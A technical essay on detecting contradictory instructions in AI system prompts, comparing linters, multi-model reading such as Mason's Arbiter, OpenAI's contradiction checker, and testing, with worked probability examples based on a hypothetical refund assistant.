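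In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) ran a linter called PromptLint on 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed, so they may differ from what the vendors deployed. PromptLint flagged overlong sentences in 95% of them, vague quantifiers in 87%, inconsistent terminology in 81%, and weak or passive phrasing in 78%. None of these is a conflict between instructions, although inconsistent terminology could cause a checker that matches words to miss one.

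Some of the warnings also provide little information about the prompts. PromptLint's count of long sentences rose almost exactly in line with document length. It agreed only weakly with another tool's count, because the two tools split lists and code into sentences differently. A rule for exposed passwords and keys flagged four prompts, but none contained actual credentials, only instructions for handling them.

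Patsakis and colleagues also used their own detector to search for pairs of opposing phrases. It found language about both conciseness and thoroughness in 286 prompts, or 70%. It flagged 116 prompts for both banning lists and requiring lists, tables or similar formatting, and 85 for instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. The researchers caution that these flags do not prove a contradiction. A prompt may reasonably require short chat messages and thorough code reviews, and the detector only records that both kinds of language occur somewhere in the file. Developers could use the flags as a list of passages to read, but not as a measure of how common conflicts are.

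A linter can also report a false fault because it checks only part of the system. *λ_A* (2026) ran a linter for missing fields on 835 agent configurations from GitHub. The researchers checked a sample of 50 reported errors by hand and found that 54% were real. In the other cases, program code outside the configuration often supplied the field. A prompt checker could make a similar mistake if the exception to a rule were in a tool description it hadn't checked.

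*When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a language for writing prompts, CNL-P, which divides a prompt into sections for the agent's role, constraints, data types, variables and steps. A linter can then check, for example, whether a variable has the right type or an allowed value. In one example, the prompt passes a user's region, stored as "JP", to a workout-planning tool that accepts only five other country codes. The linter reported the error, while GPT-4o missed it in repeated tests.

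The linter was right on all 47 test cases, and GPT-4o was right on 76.6% of them. Xing and colleagues derived the error types from CNL-P's own syntax, so the cases covered the faults the linter was built to find. The result shows that a program is more reliable than GPT-4o at checking declarations and types. The study describes no check for contradictory instructions, so the result provides no evidence about detecting them.

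CNL-P requires a name for each constraint but allows free text after it. The refund assistant's rules would be two valid constraints, and nothing would make the linter compare them. One of the study's examples contains a constraint named "FORBID" that begins "Share only safe and verified health tips". Taken literally, the label forbids the safe advice that the sentence requires, but the constraint is valid CNL-P.

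## Using other language models to read a prompt for conflicts

A rule-based evaluator finds only the kinds of fault its rules cover. None of Arbiter's five rules, for example, would catch that Codex CLI's system prompt gives the agent two identities, GPT-5.2 and Codex CLI. A developer could add a rule for that, but only after somebody had noticed the problem. Arbiter's second phase therefore has a series of language models read the whole prompt and report whatever they find.

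### How Arbiter's open-ended reading works

Mason calls this phase "undirected scouring" and describes his request to the models as deliberately vague. He asks the first model to read the system prompt carefully and note what it finds interesting, without auditing it or checking it against rules. But the full request is more specific. It lists things the model might notice, starting with instructions that seem to contradict each other, so a model that reports a contradiction in this phase had already been told it might notice one.

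The model gives each finding a category in its own words and one of four grades, which are curious, notable, concerning and alarming. "Alarming" means the fault is structurally guaranteed to cause failures. The model also lists what it didn't explore and votes on whether another model should follow. The next pass uses a different model, which receives all the earlier findings and the instruction "DO NOT repeat their findings". This model should vote to stop if, for example, it has fewer than three new findings or has mostly refined old ones. The process is designed to end after three consecutive votes to stop.

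Fifteen passes over three prompts produced 152 findings: 116 for Claude Code, 15 for Codex CLI and 21 for Gemini CLI. Mason puts the API charges at $0.27, which he notes is less than three minutes' pay at the US minimum wage. This excludes one pass by Claude Opus 4.6 that he paid for through a subscription. Somebody still has to check the findings, which would take almost 13 hours at an assumed five minutes each.

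Many of the findings were problems other than conflicts, including security gaps, ways to run up the cost of using the model, and an empty heading in Codex CLI's prompt that suggested missing text. Mason also describes a tension in all three prompts that a search for opposed keywords could easily miss. Under each prompt, the agent is supposed to persist until it has finished the task, but also to ask before acting on an ambiguous one. These instructions are compatible when the task is clear, but when it's ambiguous the agent has to decide whether stopping to ask counts as failing to persist.

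### What the author corrected

In October 2026, after an external review and his own audit of the stored data, Mason corrected three statements about his method. The measurements didn't change.

One correction concerns the stopping rule. The first version of the paper stated that the rule applied to all three prompts, but Mason had applied it in full only to Claude Code's. He ended the other two readings at the first vote to stop. The record for Claude Code shows how much stopping at that point can matter.

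| Pass | Model | New findings | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | Continue |
| 2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | Continue |
| 3 | Kimi K2.5 | 14 | Continue |
| 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | Continue |
| 5 | Grok 4.1 | 10 | Continue |
| 6 | Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | Continue |
| 7 | MiniMax M2.5 | 20 | Continue |
| 8 | Qwen3-235B | 3 | Stop |
| 9 | GLM 4.7 | 14 | Stop |
| 10 | GPT-OSS 120B | 8 | Stop |

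If the first vote to stop had ended this reading too, it would have missed the last 22 findings, 19% of the total. The readings of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI may have ended too early, so their shorter lists are weak evidence that their prompts have fewer faults.

The votes are puzzling because every model that voted to stop, on any of the three prompts, also reported at least three new findings, and GLM 4.7 reported 14. These models may have voted to stop because most of their findings only refined earlier ones, which was another permitted reason. If so, the 152 findings describe fewer than 152 distinct faults.

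The first version also named two safeguards against invented findings, human review and confirmation by other models, but Mason has withdrawn both. He had read the findings while sorting them into a taxonomy, but he didn't record whether any of them were correct, so nobody can calculate what share is. Other models couldn't confirm a finding because they were instructed not to repeat earlier ones. If GLM 4.7 had found the same contradiction as Claude Opus 4.6, it would have had to leave it out. The request also didn't include an instruction to dispute earlier findings, so an invented one could easily go unchallenged.

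Mason plans to have two people judge each finding without seeing the other's verdict. Until then, the list is best treated as passages to look at.

### Whether different models find different faults

A central claim had been that different models find categorically different kinds of fault. In the remaining correction, Mason calls this a hypothesis, because his procedure would produce varied findings even if the models were identical. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.6 would also have reported something new if told to avoid everything the first had found.

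The order in which the models ran adds to the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 went first and reported structural contradictions, among other things. Kimi K2.5 went third and concentrated on wasted resources and economic exploitation. If they had swapped places, Kimi might have reported the contradictions. The models also invented their own categories, 107 of them for Claude Code's 116 findings. With such loose labels, even one model's findings could look diverse.

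The surge at pass 7 is some evidence of a real difference between models. MiniMax M2.5 reported 20 findings right after Llama 4 Maverick reported five, although both had the same instructions and MiniMax had less left to find. But MiniMax may have a lower threshold for what counts as interesting. Each model also made only one pass over this prompt, so chance could explain part of the gap.

Mason proposes two ways to separate the effect of the models from the effect of the instruction. One is to run a single model for the same number of passes. If ten passes by one model produced equally varied findings, the instruction would be enough to explain the variety. The other is to change the order of the different models. If Kimi kept reporting resource problems wherever it came in the order, that would look like a trait of the model. Mason estimates that the single-model run would cost less than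 a dollar, but he hasn't done it.

For a developer who wants to know which findings to trust, a more useful design would have each model read the prompt several times without seeing any other findings. The developer would have to read many duplicates, but a fault that several models reported separately would have some support, and the overlap between their lists could help estimate how many faults they all missed.

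### Gemini CLI's saved preferences

Mason presents one finding as externally validated. Gemini CLI has a tool, save_memory, that stores a user's preferences, such as a favourite programming language. When a conversation grows too long, the program has a model condense the older part into a "state snapshot" with a fixed set of fields. The instructions for this step describe the snapshot as the agent's only memory. One of the models reading the prompt flagged that the snapshot has no field for saved preferences, and Mason concludes that this step is guaranteed to delete them. If he were right, this would be a hidden dependency.

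The supposed validation is a high-priority bug that Google filed and then patched in January 2026. Mason describes the bug as an endless loop in the compression system. The patch reordered the compression steps and limited the number of tokens. He regards the loop as a symptom of the missing field but doesn't explain how one would cause the other. The corrected paper's abstract still describes the finding as "independently confirmed". The bug shows that compression had a fault, but it isn't evidence that users were losing their preferences.

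The tool's documentation gives good reason to think that condensing the conversation doesn't affect the stored preferences. According to Google's *Memory Tool (`save_memory`)*, the tool appends each saved fact to a file named GEMINI.md in the user's home folder. The program sends that file's contents to the model "with every prompt", according to Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*. Compression acts on the conversation history, and Google's *Gemini CLI core* lists it separately from the service that finds and loads the memory files.

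Outside programmers who read the code describe the same arrangement. *Dive into Context Engineering* traces the text of the memory files into the system prompt, which the program rebuilds whenever it starts a chat. Compression ends by starting a chat with the condensed history, so the preferences return to the model's input. *Gemini CLI Reverse Engineering*, by a Google employee outside the Gemini CLI team, describes the same route. *Gemini CLI context compression*, sam-saffron-jarvis's notes on the code from March 2026, explains that the snapshot enters the conversation as a user message, while the system instructions are in a separate field.

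Whether the snapshot has a place for preferences may depend on the version. The version that sam-saffron-jarvis quotes has a field for constraints and preferences that the user has established, but the fields listed in *Dive into Context Engineering* don't include it.

The finding as stated is therefore probably wrong, though a narrower problem is possible. Google says the program loads the memory file in subsequent sessions. If the program doesn't also reload the file right after saving to it, a preference saved mid-session might reach the model only through the conversation until the next load, and the summary could omit it. The preference would still be on disk for the next session. Mason doesn't report testing this, but a user could do so by saving a preference, forcing compression with "/compress" and asking the agent what the preference was.

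The model reported the fault mistakenly because the text it was given did not include the code that loads the memory file. Its conclusion would have been correct if the snapshot were the agent's only memory. The linter for missing fields in agent configurations made the same kind of error when it flagged fields that program code supplied. To avoid such errors, a developer would need to give the model the relevant code or documentation along with the prompt.

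Mason also assembled Gemini CLI's prompt with every optional feature switched on. This lets a reader examine all the modules at once, but it may create combinations of instructions that no user's agent receives. If two features are never active together in a deployment, a contradiction between their instructions isn't a conflict there.

Only two of Gemini CLI's 21 findings received the grade "alarming", which means guaranteed failure. One was a conflict between the instructions to explain every tool call and to write fewer than three lines, but whether they conflict depends on how one reads the limit. Neither finding clearly deserves the grade, so the grades aren't a reliable way for a developer to decide which findings to skip.

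### OpenAI's contradiction checker

OpenAI's *Optimize Prompts* provides code for an early version of the company's prompt optimizer, in which a separate call to GPT-4.1 checks a developer's prompt only for contradictions. The developer can run this check before deploying the prompt. Other calls check for unclear output formats and for sample replies that break the prompt's rules.

The checker's instructions define a contradiction as two clauses that cannot both be followed, and they exclude overlaps and redundancies. That exclusion alone would remove much of what Arbiter reports, since most of its hand-labelled patterns were overlaps. The model is told to compare every command and prohibition with all the others, list at most five contradictions, and say so if it finds none. But the code doesn't force it to compare every pair, so it may skip some in a long prompt.

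The definition could also miss conditional conflicts such as the refund assistant's, and it covers only pairs of clauses. Asking the checker for a situation in which no reply obeys all the instructions, as in the query for a logic solver, would fix both problems. The checker receives only the developer message, so it would miss a contradiction between that message and a tool description sent separately. Because the list is limited to five, the four TodoWrite pairs in Claude Code's prompt could take up most of it.

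OpenAI tested the whole set of checkers on 20 hand-labelled examples, some with no fault, and all 20 results were correct. But it had used the same examples to choose the model and tune its instructions, so a perfect score was to be expected. Even 20 correct results on new examples would leave considerable doubt about the error rate, because a checker that is wrong 14% of the time would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time. One of the two published examples combines "Always answer in English" with a Spanish sentence forbidding English, which is much easier to spot than a conflict that depends on the situation.

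When the checker finds a problem, another model call rewrites the prompt. OpenAI gives the example of a prompt for extracting product details from web pages. One rule requires the model to return an error if any required field is missing, but a note at the end allows it to output "null" (an empty value) instead. The checker reports a contradiction, and the rewriter keeps the error rule and deletes the note.

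This isn't a conflict by a strict definition, because the note only permits an empty value, and a model that returns an error obeys both instructions. It is still a fault worth reporting, since the prompt doesn't make clear which behaviour the developer wants, and the rewriter had no way to know. The note comes last, and prompts tend to grow by addition, so somebody may have added it later because the error rule was rejecting too many products. In that case the rewrite would undo a deliberate change, and a product with no care instructions would produce an error again.

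The rewriter chooses between the conflicting instructions much as a running agent would, but the code returns a description of the contradiction along with the new prompt. A developer can use the description to reverse the choice, but copying the new prompt without reading the description makes the choice permanent without the developer noticing. The description can also help developers spot false positives, since models told to look for conflicts often flag compatible instructions.

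Checking may also save money. OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide describes contradictions using up reasoning tokens. If they do, a developer could pay for those tokens in every conversation that involves the conflict, but would pay for a check only once per edit.

### Blind spots that models share

Using several models reduces the number of missed conflicts only if the models miss different ones. Suppose that each model misses 30% of conflicts and that their misses are unrelated. Three models would then all miss the same conflict only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that a share *b* of conflicts is invisible to every model, and that each model independently misses a share *q* of the rest. The share missed by all *k* models is

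*b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*ᵏ.

If *b* is 10% and each model still misses 30% overall, *q* is about 22%. Three models together miss about 11%, four times as many as in the first case, and adding more models cannot bring the figure below 10%.

Mason warns that if leading models share blind spots, their agreement could be a false consensus, but he doesn't measure this. *VCIFBench*, the test with impossible instructions about videos, provides weak evidence of shared blind spots. If the chance of mentioning a problem were the same for every item, the overall rate of 6% would imply that at most about 54 of the 100 items should have no mention in any of their ten replies. The actual number was 65, which suggests that the models tended not to mention problems in the same items. But they were carrying out tasks, so they may have noticed some of those conflicts without mentioning them.

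Different models may all miss the same conditional conflicts, because every model that reads the refund rules might assume the customer speaks English. This is conjecture, but a developer could test it by planting direct and conditional conflicts in a real prompt and counting how many of each kind no model finds.

Models can also agree on a fault that doesn't exist. Several models given only Gemini CLI's prompt might all have concluded that compression deletes saved preferences, since none of them would have seen the code that loads the file. Mason proposes rounds, involving both people and models, in which somebody challenges the findings. To refute the Gemini CLI finding, the challenger would have needed access to the program as well as the prompt.

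## Why tests pass while a contradiction remains

Testing, which here means running the assistant on sample conversations and checking its replies, can expose a contradiction in the prompt. But a prompt can pass hundreds of tests and still contain one, so a developer who relies on testing instead of checking the prompt's text for conflicts may miss it.

### What has to happen before a test fails

A faulty program can pass its tests because a fault causes a failure only under certain conditions. Voas and Miller give three in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*. An input must make the program execute the faulty code, the code must put a wrong value into the program's data, and the wrong value must reach the output. If a later step overwrites or discards that value, the output is correct and the test doesn't reveal the fault.

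*PIE* (Voas, 1992) presents a technique for estimating how likely a faulty line is to run (execution), change the program's data (infection) and affect the output (propagation). A tool runs the program on random inputs and counts how many reach a given line. It then alters the line slightly and counts how often the data change. Finally, it puts random values into the data and counts how often the output changes. Suppose that 10% of inputs reach a line, that altering it changes the data 35% of the time, and that changed data affect the output 30% of the time. A fault on that line would then cause a wrong output for roughly 1% of inputs.

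A test can pass even when the output is wrong. According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), Li and Offutt therefore added a fourth condition, which requires the test oracle to reveal the failure. The oracle is whatever decides whether an output counts as correct.

For a test to reveal a contradiction in a prompt, the conversation must reach a situation where the instructions conflict, and the model's reply must break one of them. The test must then record evidence of the breach, and the oracle must check for it. Revealing a fault in code requires similar conditions, but prompts differ from code at each step.

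A program executes only some of its lines on any given input, so engineers can measure how much of the code their tests cover. A model receives the whole system prompt in every conversation, so the first test covers every line of it. The tests' value therefore depends on which situations they reach. Even for code, Voas and Miller prefer to measure how likely tests are to reveal a fault. By that measure, faults can be harder to find in a program with no branches, which runs in full on every input, than in a program with many.

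Faulty code can produce the right value by luck, as when a program adds 2 and 2 instead of multiplying them. A model can't satisfy contradictory instructions by luck. Once the conversation reaches a situation where two instructions conflict, every possible reply breaks at least one of them, and the only uncertainty is which one.

When a chatbot breaks an instruction, the breach usually shows in the reply, because the reply is the output. An agent can break an instruction partway through its work, for example by opening an order record it was supposed to leave closed, and still finish with a correct message. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) measured a similar effect in 386 real bugs. Errors almost always reached the check when tests ran one method at a time, but failed to reach it substantially more often when tests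 used inputs to the whole system. The paper recommends checking intermediate steps in system-level tests. For an agent, this would mean checking its tool calls as well as its final message.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that got through code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. In March 2026 the company changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning from a session once, after the user had left it idle for over an hour. The bug made the program clear reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent seemed forgetful. Only sessions that had been idle could trigger it, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The company took over a week to find the cause. The bug was in ordinary code, but instructions that conflict only under certain conditions can escape testing in the same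 ways.

### How many tests the refund conflict needs

The refund assistant's rules conflict when a customer who doesn't write in English is owed a refund. Suppose that 4% of conversations need the refund notice, that 5% are not in English, and that the two are independent. The share of conversations that reach the conflict is then

0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002,

or one in 500. If the developer tests the assistant on *n* randomly chosen conversations, the chance that all of them miss the conflict is (1 − 0.002)ⁿ. For 200 tests this is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 0.67.

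Those 200 conversations would look like reasonable coverage. On average, 8 would need a refund notice and 10 would be in another language, but only 0.4 would have both features. To have a 95% chance of reaching the conflict at least once, the developer would need

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.998,

which is about 1,500 tests. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month would meanwhile run into the conflict about 20 times a month.

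Reaching the conflict is only the first condition. The chance *e* that a single test exposes it is the product of four probabilities:

*e* = *r* × *b* × *s* × *c*.

Here *r* is the chance of reaching the situation, *b* the chance that the reply then breaks an instruction, *s* the chance that the breach is visible, and *c* the chance that the oracle checks for that breach. In the refund example, *r* is 0.002, and *b* and *s* are both 1. If the model follows each rule half the time and the oracle checks only one of them, *c* is 0.5 and *e* falls to 0.001. The chance that 200 tests all miss the conflict rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, and about 3,000 tests are now needed for a 95% chance of exposing it.

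Assuming that a model follows each rule half the time may be unrealistic. *Position, Role or Label?* found that the first of two conflicting lines in a system message usually took precedence, so a model may well favor one rule consistently. The table gives the chance that 200 random tests show no failure, assuming that each reply in the conflict situation obeys exactly one of the two rules.

| How often the model follows the language rule | Oracle checks both rules | Oracle checks only the language rule | Oracle checks only the notice rule |
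|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If the model always follows the language rule and the oracle checks only that rule, no number of tests will expose the conflict. This is quite possible, because a program can easily check a reply's language, and a developer might check nothing else.

The figures also assume that a customer's language is independent of whether they are owed a refund. If parcels sent abroad go missing more often, so that 8% of the customers who don't write in English are owed a refund, the chance that 200 tests miss the conflict falls from 0.67 to 0.45. The figures also assume that test conversations are chosen at random, which few developers do. A single test with a Spanish-speaking customer who is owed a refund is certain to reach the conflict, but a developer who thinks of writing that test is already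 close to noticing the problem.

### A passing test for each rule

A natural way to test a prompt is to write a test for each instruction. For the language rule, a developer might write a customer message asking in Spanish when a parcel will arrive, then check that the reply is entirely in Spanish. For the notice rule, the message might be from a customer writing in English to return a faulty kettle, and the developer would check that the reply contains the exact wording of the notice. The assistant passes both tests, and both results are correct.

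Every rule now has a passing test, but the suite contains the same contradiction as the prompt. One test checks that Spanish speakers get replies entirely in Spanish, and the other checks that refund replies contain an English text. No reply to a Spanish speaker who is owed a refund can pass both. The suite doesn't reveal this because it never runs both checks on the same conversation.

Mason describes a similar gap in Gemini CLI, which assembles its prompt from separate modules. He writes that each module works on its own and that the faults come from how they combine. At least one of his examples is probably mistaken, but his general point is sound, because testing modules separately can't show how they interact. He also writes that no integration test checks whether the TodoWrite passages in Claude Code's prompt are consistent, but he inferred this from the prompt without seeing Anthropic's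 tests.

Anthropic's account of a change to Claude Code's system prompt describes an interaction that tests missed. The new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression, and the company released the change on April 16. It later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic attributes the harm to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes. It doesn't claim that any of these contradicted each other, so the case shows only that a prompt can pass a narrow set of tests while its instructions interact badly.

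Suppose the refund suite does include a Spanish-speaking customer who is owed a refund, and the oracle checks both rules. Every possible reply then fails. A developer who thinks the model made a mistake may rewrite the prompt several times, give up, and drop one of the checks. Another might save the assistant's current reply as the expected answer. Either change makes the test pass. Saving the reply would also make the model's silent resolution the standard, so any later reply that resolved the conflict the other way would fail.

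A saved reply is a poor oracle because it came from the faulty prompt. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examines a related weakness in tests of ordinary programs, where a fault changes the expected value along with the actual one. The study ran one unchanged oracle against faults in two parts of the code, both at the same distance from the check, and concluded that detection depends on whether the fault also changes the value the oracle uses for comparison. This replaced the explanation held for most of the study, that oracles missed faults because they were too far from the check. A language model that grades replies against the system prompt could have a similar weakness, because the prompt supports whichever rule the assistant followed. This is conjecture, but a developer could check it by giving the grader two replies that resolve the same conflict in opposite ways.

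### How a passing test starts to fail

Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can get different replies. Suppose a test reaches the refund conflict and checks only the language rule, which the model follows in 80% of runs. Three runs in a row will all pass about half the time. The test could easily pass before a release and fail the next morning, even though nobody has changed the prompt.

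Developers may blame such a result on an unreliable test and rerun it. If the test counts as passed when any of three attempts succeeds, it passes 99% of the time. Even if the model broke the language rule in half of its replies, the test would pass 87.5% of the time. Retrying makes sense when a slow network causes the failure, but here it hides the contradiction.

Changing the model, or sometimes just one of its settings, can shift these probabilities. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Qwen3.5-27B followed the second of two conflicting lines in the system message in 11% of decided replies without a reasoning trace and 21% with one. When the lines were in two separate user messages, it followed the first in 54% of decided replies without a trace and 41% with one, so the trace setting changed which line it followed more often.

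*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for an answer that was correct under an old version of a model and is wrong under the new one. This can happen even when the new version is better on average. With a contradictory prompt, a flip need not mean that the new model is worse at anything. If the old model favoured the language rule and the new one favours the notice rule, a test of the language rule will start to fail, while a test of the notice rule in the same situation will start to pass.

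Model updates can make unchanged prompts fail tests they used to pass. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe their company's search product, which turns questions into database queries. Its prompts, written for GPT-4-32k, passed the whole regression suite on that model but only 98% of it on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. More explicit prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. The failures included invented column names and missing sort orders, and the researchers don't attribute any of them to contradictory instructions.

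However, one cause they discuss could make a contradiction start causing failures after a model update. They quote OpenAI's advice that GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely than earlier models and infers implicit rules less strongly. An unstated exception is an implicit rule. A prompt might therefore work until an update and then start to fail if its author relied on the model to treat a narrow instruction as an exception to a broad one.

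A developer may not know when the model has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function produced with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suggest that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. The evidence is only one function and two days of results, so random variation between replies seems at least as likely. The developer can't tell the two explanations apart, and neither would lead them to reread the prompt.

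### Agent-written code that passed its tests

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 programming tasks with known security weaknesses to seven agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini, and collected 1,030 usable traces, or records of the agents' work. They looked for code that ran correctly and passed the available functional checks, but that a security scanner or a risk score then flagged. They found 252 such cases, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures. In 39 of the 170, the agent had attempted a relevant but incomplete defence.

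In one case, an agent had to repair code that built a system command from user input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

The study concerns the security of code, and none of its cases involved a conflict between instructions, so it supports only the general point that a serious fault can remain when tests pass. The 170 cases also don't give a general rate, because the researchers chose many of the tasks to fill gaps in their classification of failures and used a single, fairly old model. The verdicts also involve some judgement. A second researcher who independently reviewed 35 cases rejected 3 of the 27 that the first had accepted.

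Bai and colleagues argue that better test coverage alone is unlikely to eliminate these failures, because the tests were never designed to check security. The oracle does have that limitation, but in their own example the tests also didn't reach the failure. A test with a malicious input could have triggered the dangerous call, and a check for the inserted command's effects would then have exposed the problem. Detecting the refund conflict likewise requires both a test that reaches it and an oracle that checks the right rule.

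### When a conflict can stay

A developer might reasonably see no reason to repair a conflict that never causes a failure. Mason partly agrees, noting that a finding can receive his most serious grade and still be "operationally irrelevant". Repairs also carry some risk, because a small edit to a prompt can have unexpected effects. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw its length limit after four days.

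Leaving the conflict alone is reasonable when the developer knows which situation triggers it and would accept any way the model might resolve it. The TodoWrite lines in Claude Code's prompt could be such a case, since the agent can finish a commit with or without a to-do list. It can also be reasonable when the breach matters only slightly and happens so rarely that fixing it isn't worth the effort. In the refund example, 20 customers out of 10,000 get a reply that breaks a rule. The shop may not care if the English notice is only a courtesy, but if the law requires that exact text, each reply without it is a potential legal problem.

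Passing every test does not show that a conflict is harmless. After 200 random tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 150 conversations in 10,000. That limit covers only failures that the oracle can detect. Voas and Miller make a similar point about flight software and medical devices, for which random testing soon becomes impractical as the only evidence of reliability. The faults that survive long testing are the ones that rarely trigger, but they can still do great harm.

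A harmless conflict can also become harmful, for example if the shop starts selling in another country or a new model tends to follow the other rule. A developer who leaves a conflict in place should therefore record which model and which customers the decision assumed, and review it when either changes. For the refund assistant, adding an exception to the language rule is less work.

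## How static analysis, testing and other fault-finding methods compare

No one seems to have directly compared reading a system prompt for conflicts with testing the assistant for them. Researchers have compared reading ordinary programs with testing them since the 1980s, and some of the results are useful for prompts.

### Reading code against running it

Basili and Selby (1985; journal version 1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 74 people look for 34 faults in four small programs. The participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors, and each used three techniques. In code reading, they worked out what the program did from its text alone and compared that with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong outputs. In structural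 testing, they chose inputs that would execute every statement, and saw the specification only afterwards.

The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by testing (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75), and 1.49 more per hour. They did so even though they had mostly used functional testing in their jobs and the code had no comments. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well, and in the other, no technique was detectably better. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, a NASA summary, also ranks code reading first, but it may describe the same experiment.

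Testers reported only 70.3% of the faults that were visible in their programs' output. The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. Code readers' estimates correlated fairly well with the true share (0.79), but functional testers' estimates did not correlate with it. A developer who has only tested an assistant may therefore have little idea how many faults remain.

Code reading found more interface faults, which concern how parts of a program fit together, while functional testing found more faults in the order and conditions of a program's steps. Contradictory instructions are somewhat like interface faults, because each instruction is fine by itself.

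### How many known bugs static detectors find

A static detector also works from the text of a program, but it looks only for patterns programmed into it. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three popular detectors on 15 Java projects with 594 known bugs and checked each apparent detection by hand. Together, the detectors found about 27 of the bugs and missed the other 95.5%. Each detector found mostly different bugs. Some of the missed bugs were close to patterns the detectors already covered, but others were specific to the program's purpose and matched no general pattern.

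Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java*, tested six tools on 1,425 bugs and found that each detected between 0.3% and 10.2% of them. They counted detections by comparing a tool's warnings on the faulty version with those on the repaired one. Most of the warnings did not identify the cause of the bug. They also note that earlier researchers had reached a much more favourable conclusion using different bugs and a different way of counting detections.

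The list of patterns may limit these tools more than static analysis itself does. Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) summarises a study by Mehrpour and LaToza, who turned problems found by human reviewers into rules a tool could apply. They estimate that future tools with enough such rules could catch as many as three quarters of bugs, but somebody would still have to write the rules.

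In a newer study, *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) compared five static analyzers with 13 fuzzers. A fuzzer runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and checks for illegal states, such as a write outside the program's memory. The researchers used a collection of 112 real bugs from seven open-source programs. The collection's creators had put these bugs back into newer versions of the code.

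| | Static analyzers found it | Static analyzers missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers found it | 10 | 33 |
| Fuzzers missed it | 30 | 39 |

The two approaches found almost entirely different bugs. The static analyzers' total of 40 is probably too high, because a tool got credit for reporting a similar type of fault in the right place, even if its report described a different problem. After checking by hand, Hassler and colleagues concluded that most of the bugs were missed by every tool.

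### What carries over to prompts

Reading a prompt and testing it will probably find different conflicts too. A reader can see that "always use bullet points" contradicts "never use bullet points", but may miss two rules that conflict only when a Spanish-speaking customer is owed a refund. A test of that case will produce a reply that breaks one of the rules, though the tester may not notice, as Basili and Selby's testers often didn't.

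The low detection rates of static tools apply less well to prompt checkers. If a programmer adds two numbers instead of multiplying them, the code is valid by itself, and a tool can't find the mistake without information about what the programmer intended. The refund assistant's two rules conflict whatever the developer intended, so a checker needs only the rules and some facts about the shop. But a prompt checker has to interpret English, which is less exact than the Java that a static detector analyzes.

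Basili and Selby also left out faults in specifications, and a system prompt is more like a specification than like code. Collections of known bugs contain only bugs that somebody noticed. They would be unlikely to include a contradiction that a model always resolves silently, so these studies can't show how well any method finds such contradictions.

### Language models as readers of requirements and warnings

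In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check a car's Wi-Fi security software against its written requirements. One agent read the requirements sentence by sentence and extracted the rules that code could demonstrably break. It listed ambiguous or contradictory text separately rather than turning it into rules. Another agent then compared the code with the extracted rules.

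The method could verify more than half of the requirements that previously only testing could evaluate. The second agent produced eight findings in code that had already passed its tests, and the developers fixed one high-priority fault. The researchers saw no false positives among the findings they inspected, but they call the results preliminary and did not measure recall.

The list of defective requirements is closer to the problem of contradictory prompts. It contains 75 issues among 222 items, although many may be vague wording rather than contradictions. One passage required passwords to contain uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits and special characters, then gave an example pattern that didn't meet those conditions, and nobody noticed for more than a year. The first agent gave different results across runs on the same text, even with the model's randomness set to the minimum,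 so the researchers merged the results of up to three runs. A developer who uses a model to check a prompt should likewise not rely on one run that finds nothing.

After a method reports possible faults, somebody has to discard the false alarms. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model can do this for 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, the code that connects the operating system to hardware. Forty of the warnings were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the method.

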